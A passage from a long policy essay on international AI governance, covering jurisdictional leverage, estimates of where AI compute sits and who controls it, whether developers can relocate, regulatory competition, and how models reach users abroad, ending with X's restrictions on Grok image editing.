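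| Year | Capacity the act needs | Jurisdictions that must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 21 | A |
| 1 | 10.5 | A and B |
| 2 | 5.25 | A, B and C |
| 3 | 2.6 | A, B, C and D |

D goes from irrelevant to essential in three years, even though it acquires no more chips. The halving rate is hypothetical, but any steady fall in the requirement would eventually have the same effect.

The cut-off at 1 is approximate. Sheffrin preferred a ratio to a yes-or-no test because a seller can raise prices even when buyers could barely manage without it. She suggested, for discussion only, that the index should be above 1.1 in 95% of hours. A regulator of AI would instead want the ratio to be below 1 by some margin. If 20 units remain outside and the act might need 15 to 30, the ratio could be from 0.67 to 1.33, and the regulator should report the full range.

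Time is another difference, because a power station has to deliver electricity at the moment people use it, while a developer with half the necessary chips may be able to train for twice as long. Any estimate of the capacity needed should therefore include a deadline. It should also cover every essential input, since an attacker with plenty of chips may still lack skilled staff or a laboratory. The act is feasible only if the ratio is at least 1 for every input, so a government that controls just one can be pivotal.

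### Markets, chips and company headquarters

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European Union rules beyond Europe. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied her idea to the AI Act, then still a proposal. It distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies also sell their EU-compliant products elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law.

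The de facto effect depends on a company's costs. Suppose a company earns 20 a year in the EU and complying with EU rules costs it 5, so it stays. It can sell the compliant version everywhere or keep a looser version for other markets, which would cost 4 a year to maintain. If selling only the compliant version would lose the company 3 a year in sales elsewhere, it will sell that version worldwide. If the loss would be 6, the company will keep both versions, and the rule will protect only people in the EU.

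Siegmann and Anderljung listed five conditions that make companies more likely to sell a single version of a product across jurisdictions: a large market that multinationals serve, stricter rules than elsewhere, a capable regulator, customers who keep buying when compliance makes a product more expensive or worse, and a high cost of maintaining separate versions. They thought this outcome likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. The strictest product requirements in the EU proposal covered only an estimated 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market. They also thought that developers of general-purpose models might comply worldwide, in which case products built on their models would meet EU requirements by default.

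Making separate versions of a model for different countries is expensive when a company has to make the change early in development. A rule about training data could therefore affect models used far beyond the country that adopts it, but a rule requiring a filter on dangerous requests probably won't, because a company can switch the filter off country by country.

CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) calls the EU's position in AI geopolitics "pivotal", even though most companies with frontier models are American. In the formal sense, the EU is pivotal only for companies that would rather comply than leave. Its large market gives it little hold over military laboratories or criminal groups, and weak control over models that developers use only internally. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that the AI Act imposes some duties during development, but that tools never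 meant for the market remain largely outside any formal rules.

A government can also be pivotal because it controls something scarce. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in 2019 that many global networks depend on a few hubs, and that a government with authority over a hub can spy on its users or cut them off. One of their examples was SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Advanced chipmaking has such hubs in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States. A buyer needs all three, so any one of these governments can stop most new supplies, but if one has already done so, a second refusal adds little.

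A chip ban can affect people who would never sell anything in Europe, but it doesn't remove the chips they already have. If outsiders own 25 units and a harmful act needs 21, a ban on new sales comes too late to prevent it. Bans also give their targets a strong reason to build their own chip factories, so using them may gradually make them less effective.

The government of a company's home country has the widest reach over that company, because it can give orders about training and internal use as well as release. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models, using criteria it has not specified. If so, one government is deciding when customers in every country get a model. Such a government can make a safeguard work, but it has this power only over its own companies, and it may not want to slow them down.

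The United States has all three kinds of power: a large market, a hold on chip supply and authority over leading developers. The EU has a large market, and one of its members controls a machine essential to chipmaking. Most other countries have too little of any of the three to decide the result alone, so they have good reason to act as a bloc.

### Tying trade to compliance

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a way for countries to combine their market power with control of scarce inputs. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. Member countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to that jurisdiction.

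To qualify, a country would need suitable laws and the ability to enforce them. In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, the country would license large training runs, the companies behind them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. National regulators would inspect the companies in their own country, so a country with a frontier developer would not have to reveal its secrets to foreign inspectors. The organisation could handle technical monitoring for countries that can't afford their own inspectors.

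Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits countries' oversight of air safety, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if that oversight falls short of ICAO standards. Downloads are harder to stop than planes, though, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is hard to control and that export rules would have to develop further.

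Suppose a country earns 30 a year from AI-related exports and 10 a year from business that its lax rules attract. If the members make up a share m of its export market, staying outside costs it 30 × m, so it should join once m is above one third, where that loss exceeds 10. When the members make up 40% of the market, staying outside would cost it 12, so it joins. If one large member then leaves and the share falls to 25%, the loss is only 7.5 and the country leaves too, which reduces m for everyone else.

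Trager and colleagues foresaw this danger. In the stronger version of their plan, countries must write the trade restrictions into their own laws to get certified. This makes enforcement the default, so nobody has to organise a new campaign each time a country breaks the rules. But they concede that if a few key markets left, others could follow in a cascade, and that the stronger version would take more political will to launch.

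The example also shows why an import ban may not be enough. A haven's business grows more profitable as its rivals close. If being the last haven were worth 50 a year, losing all 30 in exports would not persuade it to close. Members would also have to deny it the chips it needs to serve its customers. Even both measures might fail against a country as large as the United States, which could retaliate, as it threatened to do over the global minimum tax.

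In support of trade measures, Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects. But governments may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The same selection problem made it hard to measure the effect of signing the IMF's rules.

### A baseline among three jurisdictions

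Mehta considers unanimity unrealistic and suggests a smaller coalition. In this proposal, a common baseline among the United States, the EU and "a third major jurisdiction" would do much to deter regulatory arbitrage, and mutual recognition and export controls would discourage others from taking advantage of it. The proposal is a single sentence in a longer plan for bank-style safety buffers at AI companies. Mehta doesn't name the third jurisdiction or analyze what it would add.

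The right third member depends on the harm. If the aim is to stop American developers from moving abroad to escape a rule, the third member should be the country that would attract them most, a rich one with dependable courts, electricity and access to chips. If the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from any attacker who looks hard enough, the third member has to be the country outside the agreement with the most capable models, probably China. An agreement with China would be much harder to reach and to check. If the first two members already exceed the threshold, as A and B do at 80%, a third would for now only insure against one of them leaving.

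Three members could also be too few. A coalition of A, B and C would cover 95% of capability but still fail in the year when the harmful act needs only 2.6 units.

### The case for signing up everyone

The best case for broad adoption starts with legitimacy. AI can harm people in every country, and Trager and colleagues observe that some countries lack meaningful representation in decisions about it. A government that didn't help write a rule has less reason to help enforce it, for example by handing over evidence after an attack. ICANN, the private body that manages internet domain names, has done parts of its job well, but governments and others often criticise it for lacking legitimate oversight.

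Legitimacy doesn't require universal adoption from the start. Trager and colleagues want seats for countries with and without frontier developers, but also recommend exploring an agreement among a smaller group that others could join later. They accept that powerful countries may need extra influence because they might not take part otherwise. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

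Supporters also hope that adoption spreads shared norms. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) provides a partial test. Almost all twenty jurisdictions regulate the same four functions in similar language, drawing on the same few international documents. They differ on nearly everything else, including which models they cover. Seventeen define these models, but only the EU and South Korea define them by a property of the model itself, with a numerical threshold. The de jure Brussels effect therefore looks weak on this point. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports similar disagreements over definitions and scope, including among American states. Shared language may make later agreement easier, but for now a developer could face a duty in one country and none in another for the same model.

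Adding jurisdictions to an agreement can also weaken it. Suppose A and B, which account for 85% of the total risk, agree on a standard that removes 60% of their share, or 51% of the total. To bring in C and D, they have to weaken the standard until it removes only 40% of the total. The broader agreement is then worse for a total-effort harm, but it may be better for a weakest-link harm, because the stricter agreement leaves C and D open to any attacker.

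The value of breadth therefore varies with the subject. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from international rules for testing models, monitoring incidents and overseeing companies that rent out computing power, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution. That makes sense if a few governments together can control chips, whereas customers can rent computing power in many countries.

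The most persuasive argument for covering many countries is that it could prevent future havens. A country without an AI industry today may become a haven later, and it will probably be easiest to persuade before it has an industry to protect. Few countries are plausible havens for developers, but many more could serve people who only want to run a finished model. Trager and colleagues expected many countries to gain access to capabilities that could harm society.

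A country without an AI industry gives up little by signing an agreement on AI and passing a law to carry it out, so its signature is weak evidence of what it will do later. Its parliament can repeal the law when a data-centre company first offers to build there. The country would have more reason to keep the law if repealing it meant losing export markets and chip supplies, provided that the largest markets were still in the agreement.

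## Where AI computing power sits, who controls it and whether developers can move

The voting example used invented shares of capability. Researchers have estimated the real shares of compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. By the most direct estimate, 72% of the world's compute is in the United States. But a chip's location doesn't determine who controls it. An American company can own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a customer in Brazil, which gives all three governments some claim over what happens there.

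### Estimates of where the chips are

Nobody publishes a full list of the world's AI chips, so researchers have to infer where they are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried several methods. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so each TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

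Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, estimates that 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The 72% figure comes from customs records and data on domestic chip production.

In an older estimate, for May 2025, Epoch AI put the United States' share at about three quarters and China's at 15%. That estimate used a list of large chip clusters that covered only about 10 to 20% of the world's total. The two estimates count different things, so the newer figure of 10% does not necessarily mean that China's share fell. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also used the cluster data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

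Epoch AI also looks for individual data centres, starting from news reports and company announcements and then searching satellite pictures for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Its researchers estimate how much power the computers use from the number and size of the cooling units. They then estimate how much compute the site holds from that power and what is known about which chips the owner was buying at the time. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists 99 sites, and the five largest are all in the United States. Epoch AI calculates that the list covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, though the true figure could be from 30 to 79%.

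This list can't be used to work out national shares, because it is missing 54% of the world's compute. Only three of the 86 sites on an earlier version were Chinese, and Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes that low count to the limits of open sources. If 90% of the listed compute were American, the American share of the world total could be anywhere from 41% to 95%, depending on where the missing compute is.

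Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) notes that this figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Smuggling may explain much of the gap between 5% and 10%. Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world total, so the total is around 20 million and the Chinese companies' 5% is around 1 million. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought another 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would raise the Chinese share to about 8%. The share would be about 6% with Epoch's low estimate of 290,000 and about 13% with its high estimate of 1.6 million.

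| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Perhaps 10–20% of compute |
| Chips, by owner's nationality | End of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% | Chips from five leading makers, without smuggling |
| Chips, by destination | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Chips delivered since 2022 |
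| Individual data centres | December 2026 | most sites | few sites | 46% of compute (30–79%) |

Estimates also depend on what they count. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites a Synergy Research Group estimate that the United States has only 54% of worldwide computing capacity, but that figure includes more than AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried two methods, one adding up every chip that China could have obtained by any route and the other working backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. The second should include compute that those companies rent abroad, which the first would miss.

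The estimates in the table don't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and the terms for any one data centre are often secret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate attempt to estimate how much computing power each leading developer uses.

### Territory, owner and chip maker

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divided control over compute into three levels: how much compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They counted the "cloud regions" of nine large cloud companies, which together have about 70% of the world market. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres in one area, such as Frankfurt or Singapore, where customers can rent computers.

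An Oxford census found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries. The chips were suitable for training models in 24 of the countries and only for running them in the other nine. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* breaks down the same 132 regions by the nationality of the cloud company.

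| | AI regions on its territory | AI regions its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (second column: all European companies) | 27 | 6 |
| Everywhere else | 57 | none counted |

The EU hosts slightly more regions than the United States, but American companies run two thirds of the total, and at least 61 of their 87 regions must be outside the United States. The last row has no companies because the nine in the census were all American, Chinese or European, so the table doesn't cover smaller local providers.

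At the third level, the United States and China are the only countries whose own companies supply AI chips. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* reports that American chip makers account for over 95% of the world's AI accelerators. It's unclear what the 95% is a percentage of, because the census recorded which chips customers could rent in each place but not how many there were.

OECD's *The geography of AI compute* identifies the method's main limitation, which is that the census counts AI regions but not the amount of compute in each. This is a serious limitation, because the United States has 20% of the AI regions in the census but about 72% of the world's AI compute. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins carried out an earlier round in October 2023, reported in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, and found 27 regions with AI chips in China and 22 in the United States. But eight of the nine regions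 in the world that offered the H100, then the best chip for training, were American. The census also leaves out private data centres. It therefore misses the largest known AI site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI rather than to one of the nine cloud companies the census covers.

So the census is a poor guide to how much compute a country has, but it helps show which governments might have authority over that compute. A government that wants to inspect machines needs them on its territory, but authority over the owner may be enough if it wants cloud companies to check their customers. The EU is weak at the ownership level and has begun to respond with its Cloud and AI Development Act. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* says the Act sets four tiers of requirements for European ownership and local hosting, depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

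### One data centre, several governments

Richardson and colleagues examined what the ownership level means in law. They collected data on 775 existing or planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use. Chinese companies operated 5% by value. Because a state can regulate its own companies abroad, the American government has a possible legal claim over roughly half of this foreign investment.

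The 48% figure could be too low or too high. Richardson and colleagues found no named operator for projects worth 36% of the total. If American companies ran the same share of these projects as of the others, their overall share would be 75%, but unnamed operators may well be local more often than named ones. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before several very large projects in the Gulf, and they use money as a stand-in for computing power.

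Having a legal claim over computing power doesn't necessarily mean controlling it. Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia, and a Brazilian developer rents part of it to train a model that might help people break into hospital computers. The setting is realistic, since Amazon and Microsoft have both opened or announced cloud regions there, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

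Malaysia has jurisdiction over servers on its territory, so it can send in inspectors, seize the machines or cut off the electricity. But its officials may not know who the customer is, and they can't tell what the model can do by looking at the servers.

The United States has authority over the cloud company, so from Washington it can order the company to identify the developer, keep records or close the account. The United States and China already have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues see cloud companies as possible record-keepers and enforcers for governments.

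Brazil has authority over the developer and can order it to test the model or stop the training, but the evidence is in Malaysia on an American company's machines.

If all three governments want the training stopped, any of them can probably stop it. It is harder when their laws conflict. If Malaysia forbade the cloud company from giving the records to the United States, the company would have to break one country's law. It would probably obey the country where it has more to lose, which for an American cloud company is usually the United States. Lehdonvirta and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that laws about machines in other countries are hard to enforce and that other states contest them, so the host country is better placed to impose its rules.

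The American claim also depends on who owns the data centre. If the cloud company sold it to a Malaysian firm, the United States could no longer give orders to the operator. It would have only its influence over the supply of new chips, which works more slowly.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Amazon and Google can run a model only within a region the customer chooses, and Anthropic lets customers choose between "us" and "global". A government could therefore require certain uses to stay in certain places without waiting for new technology, but customers can also use these options to pick the place with the lightest rules.

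### Export rules and remote access

American export controls work at the third level, the chip. Nvidia's official sales to China paused in 2025 after the United States tightened its rules on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The United States later permitted sales of the H200, but only if the exporter shows that the sale will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. That condition protects American buyers' supply but does not make the Chinese buyer's model safer.

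The controls seem to limit how much AI compute China can produce. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. But China would presumably have fallen somewhat behind even without the controls, so they don't explain the whole gap.

Some chips reach China despite export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The two figures should roughly match. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although customs figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. In *Courting the “compute neutrals”*, Seer and Tseng call Malaysia a critical node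 in the diversion of compute to China.

A Chinese company can rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that chips, unlike missiles, can be used remotely. As of April 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China, subject to restrictions on how they used it and checks against sanctions lists, according to Epoch AI's *Chip Smuggling*.

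Whether renting American cloud compute is a loophole depends on what the controls are for. Renting lets Chinese companies regain some of the compute that the controls deny them, but it also lets the American cloud company cut them off. Closing an account achieves little, though, once the tenant has finished a training run and downloaded the model to its own machines.

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to limit both chip sales and foreign data centres with its "AI diffusion" rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* predicted that the rule would hurt data-centre operators in the middle tier, including those in Malaysia, Brazil and the Middle East, and push chips towards large American cloud companies. Those companies would have had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. The Trump administration rescinded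 the rule that May, so we don't know how many chips it would have kept in the United States.

### Building in Malaysia, the Gulf and Latin America

The largest foreign plan is in the United Arab Emirates, where the local firm G42 is to build a campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies. At its full planned size it would draw 5 gigawatts, about a quarter of the 20.4-gigawatt combined capacity of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list. That comparison overstates the campus's relative size, because Epoch AI expected in 2025 that it wouldn't be completed until 2030, and the other sites will have grown by then. Saudi Arabia has plans too, including a 500-megawatt project by Humain. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, after war in Iran, could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

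A campus like Abu Dhabi's would be a poor place to escape American authority because American companies would help run it, even though the territory is Emirati. The Decoder also reports that the Emirates excluded Chinese technology in return for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products. The campus might be more useful for avoiding a European rule about where training takes place.

Malaysia already has large AI sites, including two on Epoch AI's list that belong to the company DayOne. Latin America has much less AI computing power. Brazil is the only country in South America where the Oxford census found AI chips for rent. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has courted AI companies since 2024 by promising light regulation, and in October 2025 OpenAI signed a letter of intent for a large data centre in Patagonia. The letter doesn't commit anyone to build it. As with bank lending, light rules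 may attract little investment without dependable courts.

AI safety rules have so far contributed little to the pressure to build data centres outside the United States. American voters dislike the centres' size and electricity demand, and *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* (Barnes, 2026) suggests that companies may look to Latin America for less resistance. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reports that anger about data centres and power prices helped Democrats in the November 2026 midterm elections.

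President Trump took the opposite side on 20 November 2026. He told reporters that American companies could build data centres abroad but would face "a tremendous tax" if they did. He singled out a planned site in Finland and said his administration would not allow it (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no rate, start date or list of companies, and said he had not yet told his own officials.

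It is too early to treat this as policy, but if it became policy, it might weaken American control over foreign compute. Trump's reason was that China would otherwise take all the data centres. But if American companies stopped building in Finland, Malaysia or Brazil, local or Chinese companies might build there instead. The United States would then lose its authority over the operators of those sites. It would still have control over the chips, except at sites that used Huawei's.

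### What companies say about leaving

AI companies have warned several times that strict rules would drive them away. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still a draft. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for very expensive models, and warned that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, so that warning was never tested.

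These warnings are weak evidence, because a company that wants to stop a bill has a reason to exaggerate. They still have some value, since the company knows its own costs better than the government does. The two warnings were also about different things. Altman was talking about closing a service to European customers, which would mean giving up a market, while OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 was about people and companies moving elsewhere.

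State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, replied that leaving California would not help, because the bill covered any company that did business there. California's other AI laws work similarly. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that they apply based on where the users are, wherever the company is based. To avoid them, a developer would have to give up its Californian customers.

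### Headquarters, training runs and new investment

"Moving" can mean at least three things, and a rule may affect one of them without affecting the others.

A developer's headquarters is the easiest part to move, at least on paper. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Such a move weakens only a government's claim to regulate the developer because of its nationality. It matters most for rules on training and internal use, which may apply before there are any customers, but only if the staff and machines leave too. American inspectors can still reach a developer that has a nominal headquarters in Singapore and its engineers in San Francisco.

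Moving a training run abroad is hard, even for a developer that rents all its chips. The developer can send its code and data across a border in hours, but it also needs a large enough data centre at the other end. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A run that took three months on the whole of Colossus 2 would take about three and a half years at Horinger, assuming the chips at both sites worked equally efficiently.

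Anyone building a new site as a haven for frontier training has to plan for the computing capacity that the frontier will require when the site opens. The largest AI data centres can go from empty land to operation in under two years, but the record for computing capacity at a single site has been doubling every seven months. If that continued, a site that matched today's record would have about a tenth of the record holder's capacity when it opened two years later. A rule that covered smaller models would be easier to avoid by renting computing power abroad, because those models don't need a record-breaking site.

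Owners of existing data centres also have a financial reason to stay. Epoch AI estimates that a site costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, of which $12 billion is for the building, land and utilities and $26 billion is for computers and networks. Suppose a new safety rule costs the owner of a one-gigawatt site $200 million a year. Even if the owner could move all the computers, a new site would cost another $12 billion, enough to pay for 60 years of compliance. The computers would also lose value during the move.

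A company choosing where to put its next site has not yet spent the $12 billion, so the rule's cost of $200 million a year could decide between two otherwise equal countries, though countries are rarely equal. A gigawatt used all year is 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a price difference of about 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour would matter as much as the rule. A year's delay in getting a permit or a grid connection could easily matter more.

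Strict rules could therefore move the most compute by redirecting new investment, which matters more in AI than in most industries because the stock of chips is so young. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that growth continues and few chips retire, the chips sold in the next year will make up about 60% of all AI compute by the end of that year. If half of those new chips went to other countries and no chips left the United States, the American share would fall from 72% to about 59% in a year.

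That calculation also limits what anyone can conclude from the current map. A government watching for departing companies would miss such a shift, because every existing site would still be running.

### Could the United States stop a developer from leaving?

The United States could quite possibly stop an AI developer from moving abroad, at least if the developer tried to take everything with it. To escape American authority completely, a company would need chips, money, staff and model parameters outside the country. Under American export rules, shipping controlled chips abroad counts as an export even if nobody sells them, and the president can change which items need a licence without a vote in Congress. He also needs no vote to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets him block transactions involving a foreign interest once he has declared an unusual and extraordinary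 threat from abroad.

The company could not easily hide an attempt to move abroad, since it would have to move hundreds or thousands of people and billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Banks and shipping firms that do business in the United States would be reluctant to help. The government could also press chip makers not to sell the company replacements, and it would probably want to, because both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. If this is right, Congress should give little weight to threats to leave when it debates a federal rule.

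A company could move its headquarters to Europe without moving any chips if it kept renting data centres in Texas. But its training runs would remain under American authority, so the company would escape very little of it.

The government could block a frontier developer from moving abroad even though it has been quite relaxed about chip exports. It has agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China and has supported the campus in Abu Dhabi. But Nvidia's profits from those sales stay mostly in the United States, whereas if a frontier developer left, the country would lose the company.

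The legal powers over things other than chips are less certain. It's unclear how far current export rules cover a model's parameters, and the emergency law has an exception for "informational materials" that a company might try to use. Staff can resign and join a foreign competitor. A recent court ruling against Trump's tariffs suggests that the emergency law does not allow him to impose a tax, so he would probably need Congress, or some other law, for his tax on foreign data centres. An outright ban on particular transactions would have a firmer legal basis.

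Perhaps the most important limit on these federal powers is that they apply only at national borders. They do not stop a company from moving from California to Texas to avoid a state rule tied to location. Britain and France can't use them to keep a developer and would need similar powers of their own. China may have such powers. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, which had already moved to Singapore, China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules.

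A government that can stop AI developers from moving abroad can use that power for purposes other than safety. The US government, for example, could keep a developer in the country and then impose very few safety requirements on it.

### The race to loosen the rules

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats relocation as part of a larger contest between governments and companies. Governments use AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property to favour their own interests. Companies respond by playing governments off against one another or trying to capture the regulators. This creates a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation, where companies face many different rules at once.

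Suppose five countries each require a $3 million safety test, and a developer sells in all five. If each country's rule covers only companies based there, the developer pays for one test and can avoid even that by moving its headquarters to a sixth country. If each rule covers every company that sells there, the developer can't avoid the tests by moving, but it pays $15 million for five tests that may largely repeat one another. If the countries also accept each other's tests, it pays $3 million and still can't avoid testing without leaving all five markets.

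The last arrangement looks best, and Lancieri and his co-authors expect governments with similar interests to form clubs to try it. They also expect these clubs to struggle, because the stakes are high and governments want different things, and they think this could push countries towards isolation instead. They base these predictions on the history of fields such as privacy and competition law, and clubs for AI may prove easier or harder to form.

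Critics of deregulation also argue that a country that loosens its rules to get ahead gains nothing if its rivals do the same. Suppose two countries each have strict rules. Loosening them in either country creates extra risk equivalent to a loss of 6 for each country, because an AI disaster in one would also harm the other. If only one country loosens its rules, it also takes investment worth 10 from the other.

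| | Country B stays strict | Country B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Country A stays strict | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −16, B: +4 |
| Country A loosens | A: +4, B: −16 | A: −12, B: −12 |

A and B are each better off loosening, whatever the other does. So both loosen and end up at −12 instead of 0, and neither gains any investment. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

But countries fall into this trap only if enough investment moves. If loosening attracted investment worth only 4, a country that loosened its rules alone would end up at −2, worse than if it had stayed strict. If the other country had already loosened, A would still do worse by loosening, ending up at −12 instead of −10. In this example, the race starts only when the investment at stake is worth more than 6, the harm a country does to itself by loosening.

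Governments may therefore compete to loosen their rules when the facts don't justify it. A government that believes strict rules will drive every developer abroad will loosen them, and its neighbour will feel obliged to follow. But a government may also loosen its rules because it thinks they are slowing its own companies in a contest with China, whether or not any of them would move. Making it harder for companies to leave would not change that government's mind.

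If a government is really holding back because it fears developers will leave, it can reduce what it stands to lose by applying its rules to developers that sell in its market, wherever they are based. This doesn't work for training and internal use, which don't require customers in the country. To cover those, the government would need an agreement with the few other countries that have enough chips.

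## How AI systems reach users outside the rules that shaped them

A model in a Texas data centre can answer a question from Jakarta within seconds, with only text crossing the border. Rules about where developers train their models therefore don't determine what people abroad can do with those models. That depends largely on whether users get the model through the developer's own service, through another company that runs it, or as a downloadable file.

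### Three routes to a user

When a developer runs its own service, its customer checks, monitoring and filters work as well for a user in Jakarta as for one in Texas, unless the developer switches them off for a particular country. The developer can also close an account or stop serving a country, and its home government can order it to do either. The user's government may be unable to give the developer orders, but it can block the service.

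When users reach a model through a reseller or cloud platform, a second company stands between them and the developer. The model keeps any refusals the developer trained into it, but customer checks and monitoring depend on what the second company does and what its contract with the developer requires. The second company can cut off a single customer, but the developer may not know who that customer is and might have to cut off the whole platform to stop one person.

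When a developer releases a model's weights for download, it loses these controls for good. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that the developer can't even improve the safeguards on existing copies. Only the safeguards built into the file cross the border with it, and users can remove some of those too.

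| Route | Safeguards that cross the border | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | All of them, unless the developer varies them by country | The developer, or a government with authority over it |
| Reseller or cloud platform | Refusals trained into the model, plus whatever checks the platform runs | The platform for one customer, the developer for the whole platform |
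| Downloadable weights | Only what is in the file, and only until someone changes it | Nobody, once a user has a private copy |

People can also use open-weight models through a cloud platform, and for the largest models they often have to. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, belongs to a family of models with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, roughly as much as 19 Nvidia H100 chips have. Few people own that much hardware, so most will rent it or pay a company to run the model for them. That company can check its customers and close their accounts, although a customer it turns away can look for a less careful host.

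This control may not last long for any given level of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

### Grok and pictures of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter pictures of real people. Many used it to undress women and children in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children that Grok generated and users spread on X. X first limited the editing feature to paying subscribers. On 14 January 2026 it announced two more restrictions, which covered different parts of the world.

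X promised two restrictions on Grok. The first was a block on editing existing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. According to the German broadcaster DW, it applied to all users, including those who paid, and X's statement gave no geographical limit. The second was a geoblock, which refuses requests based on the user's location. It stopped users from generating new images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

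Some news reports treated the two measures as the same. An Associated Press story carried by PBS, for example, described the editing block as local too. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* distinguishes them, and the wording of X's statement supports that reading.

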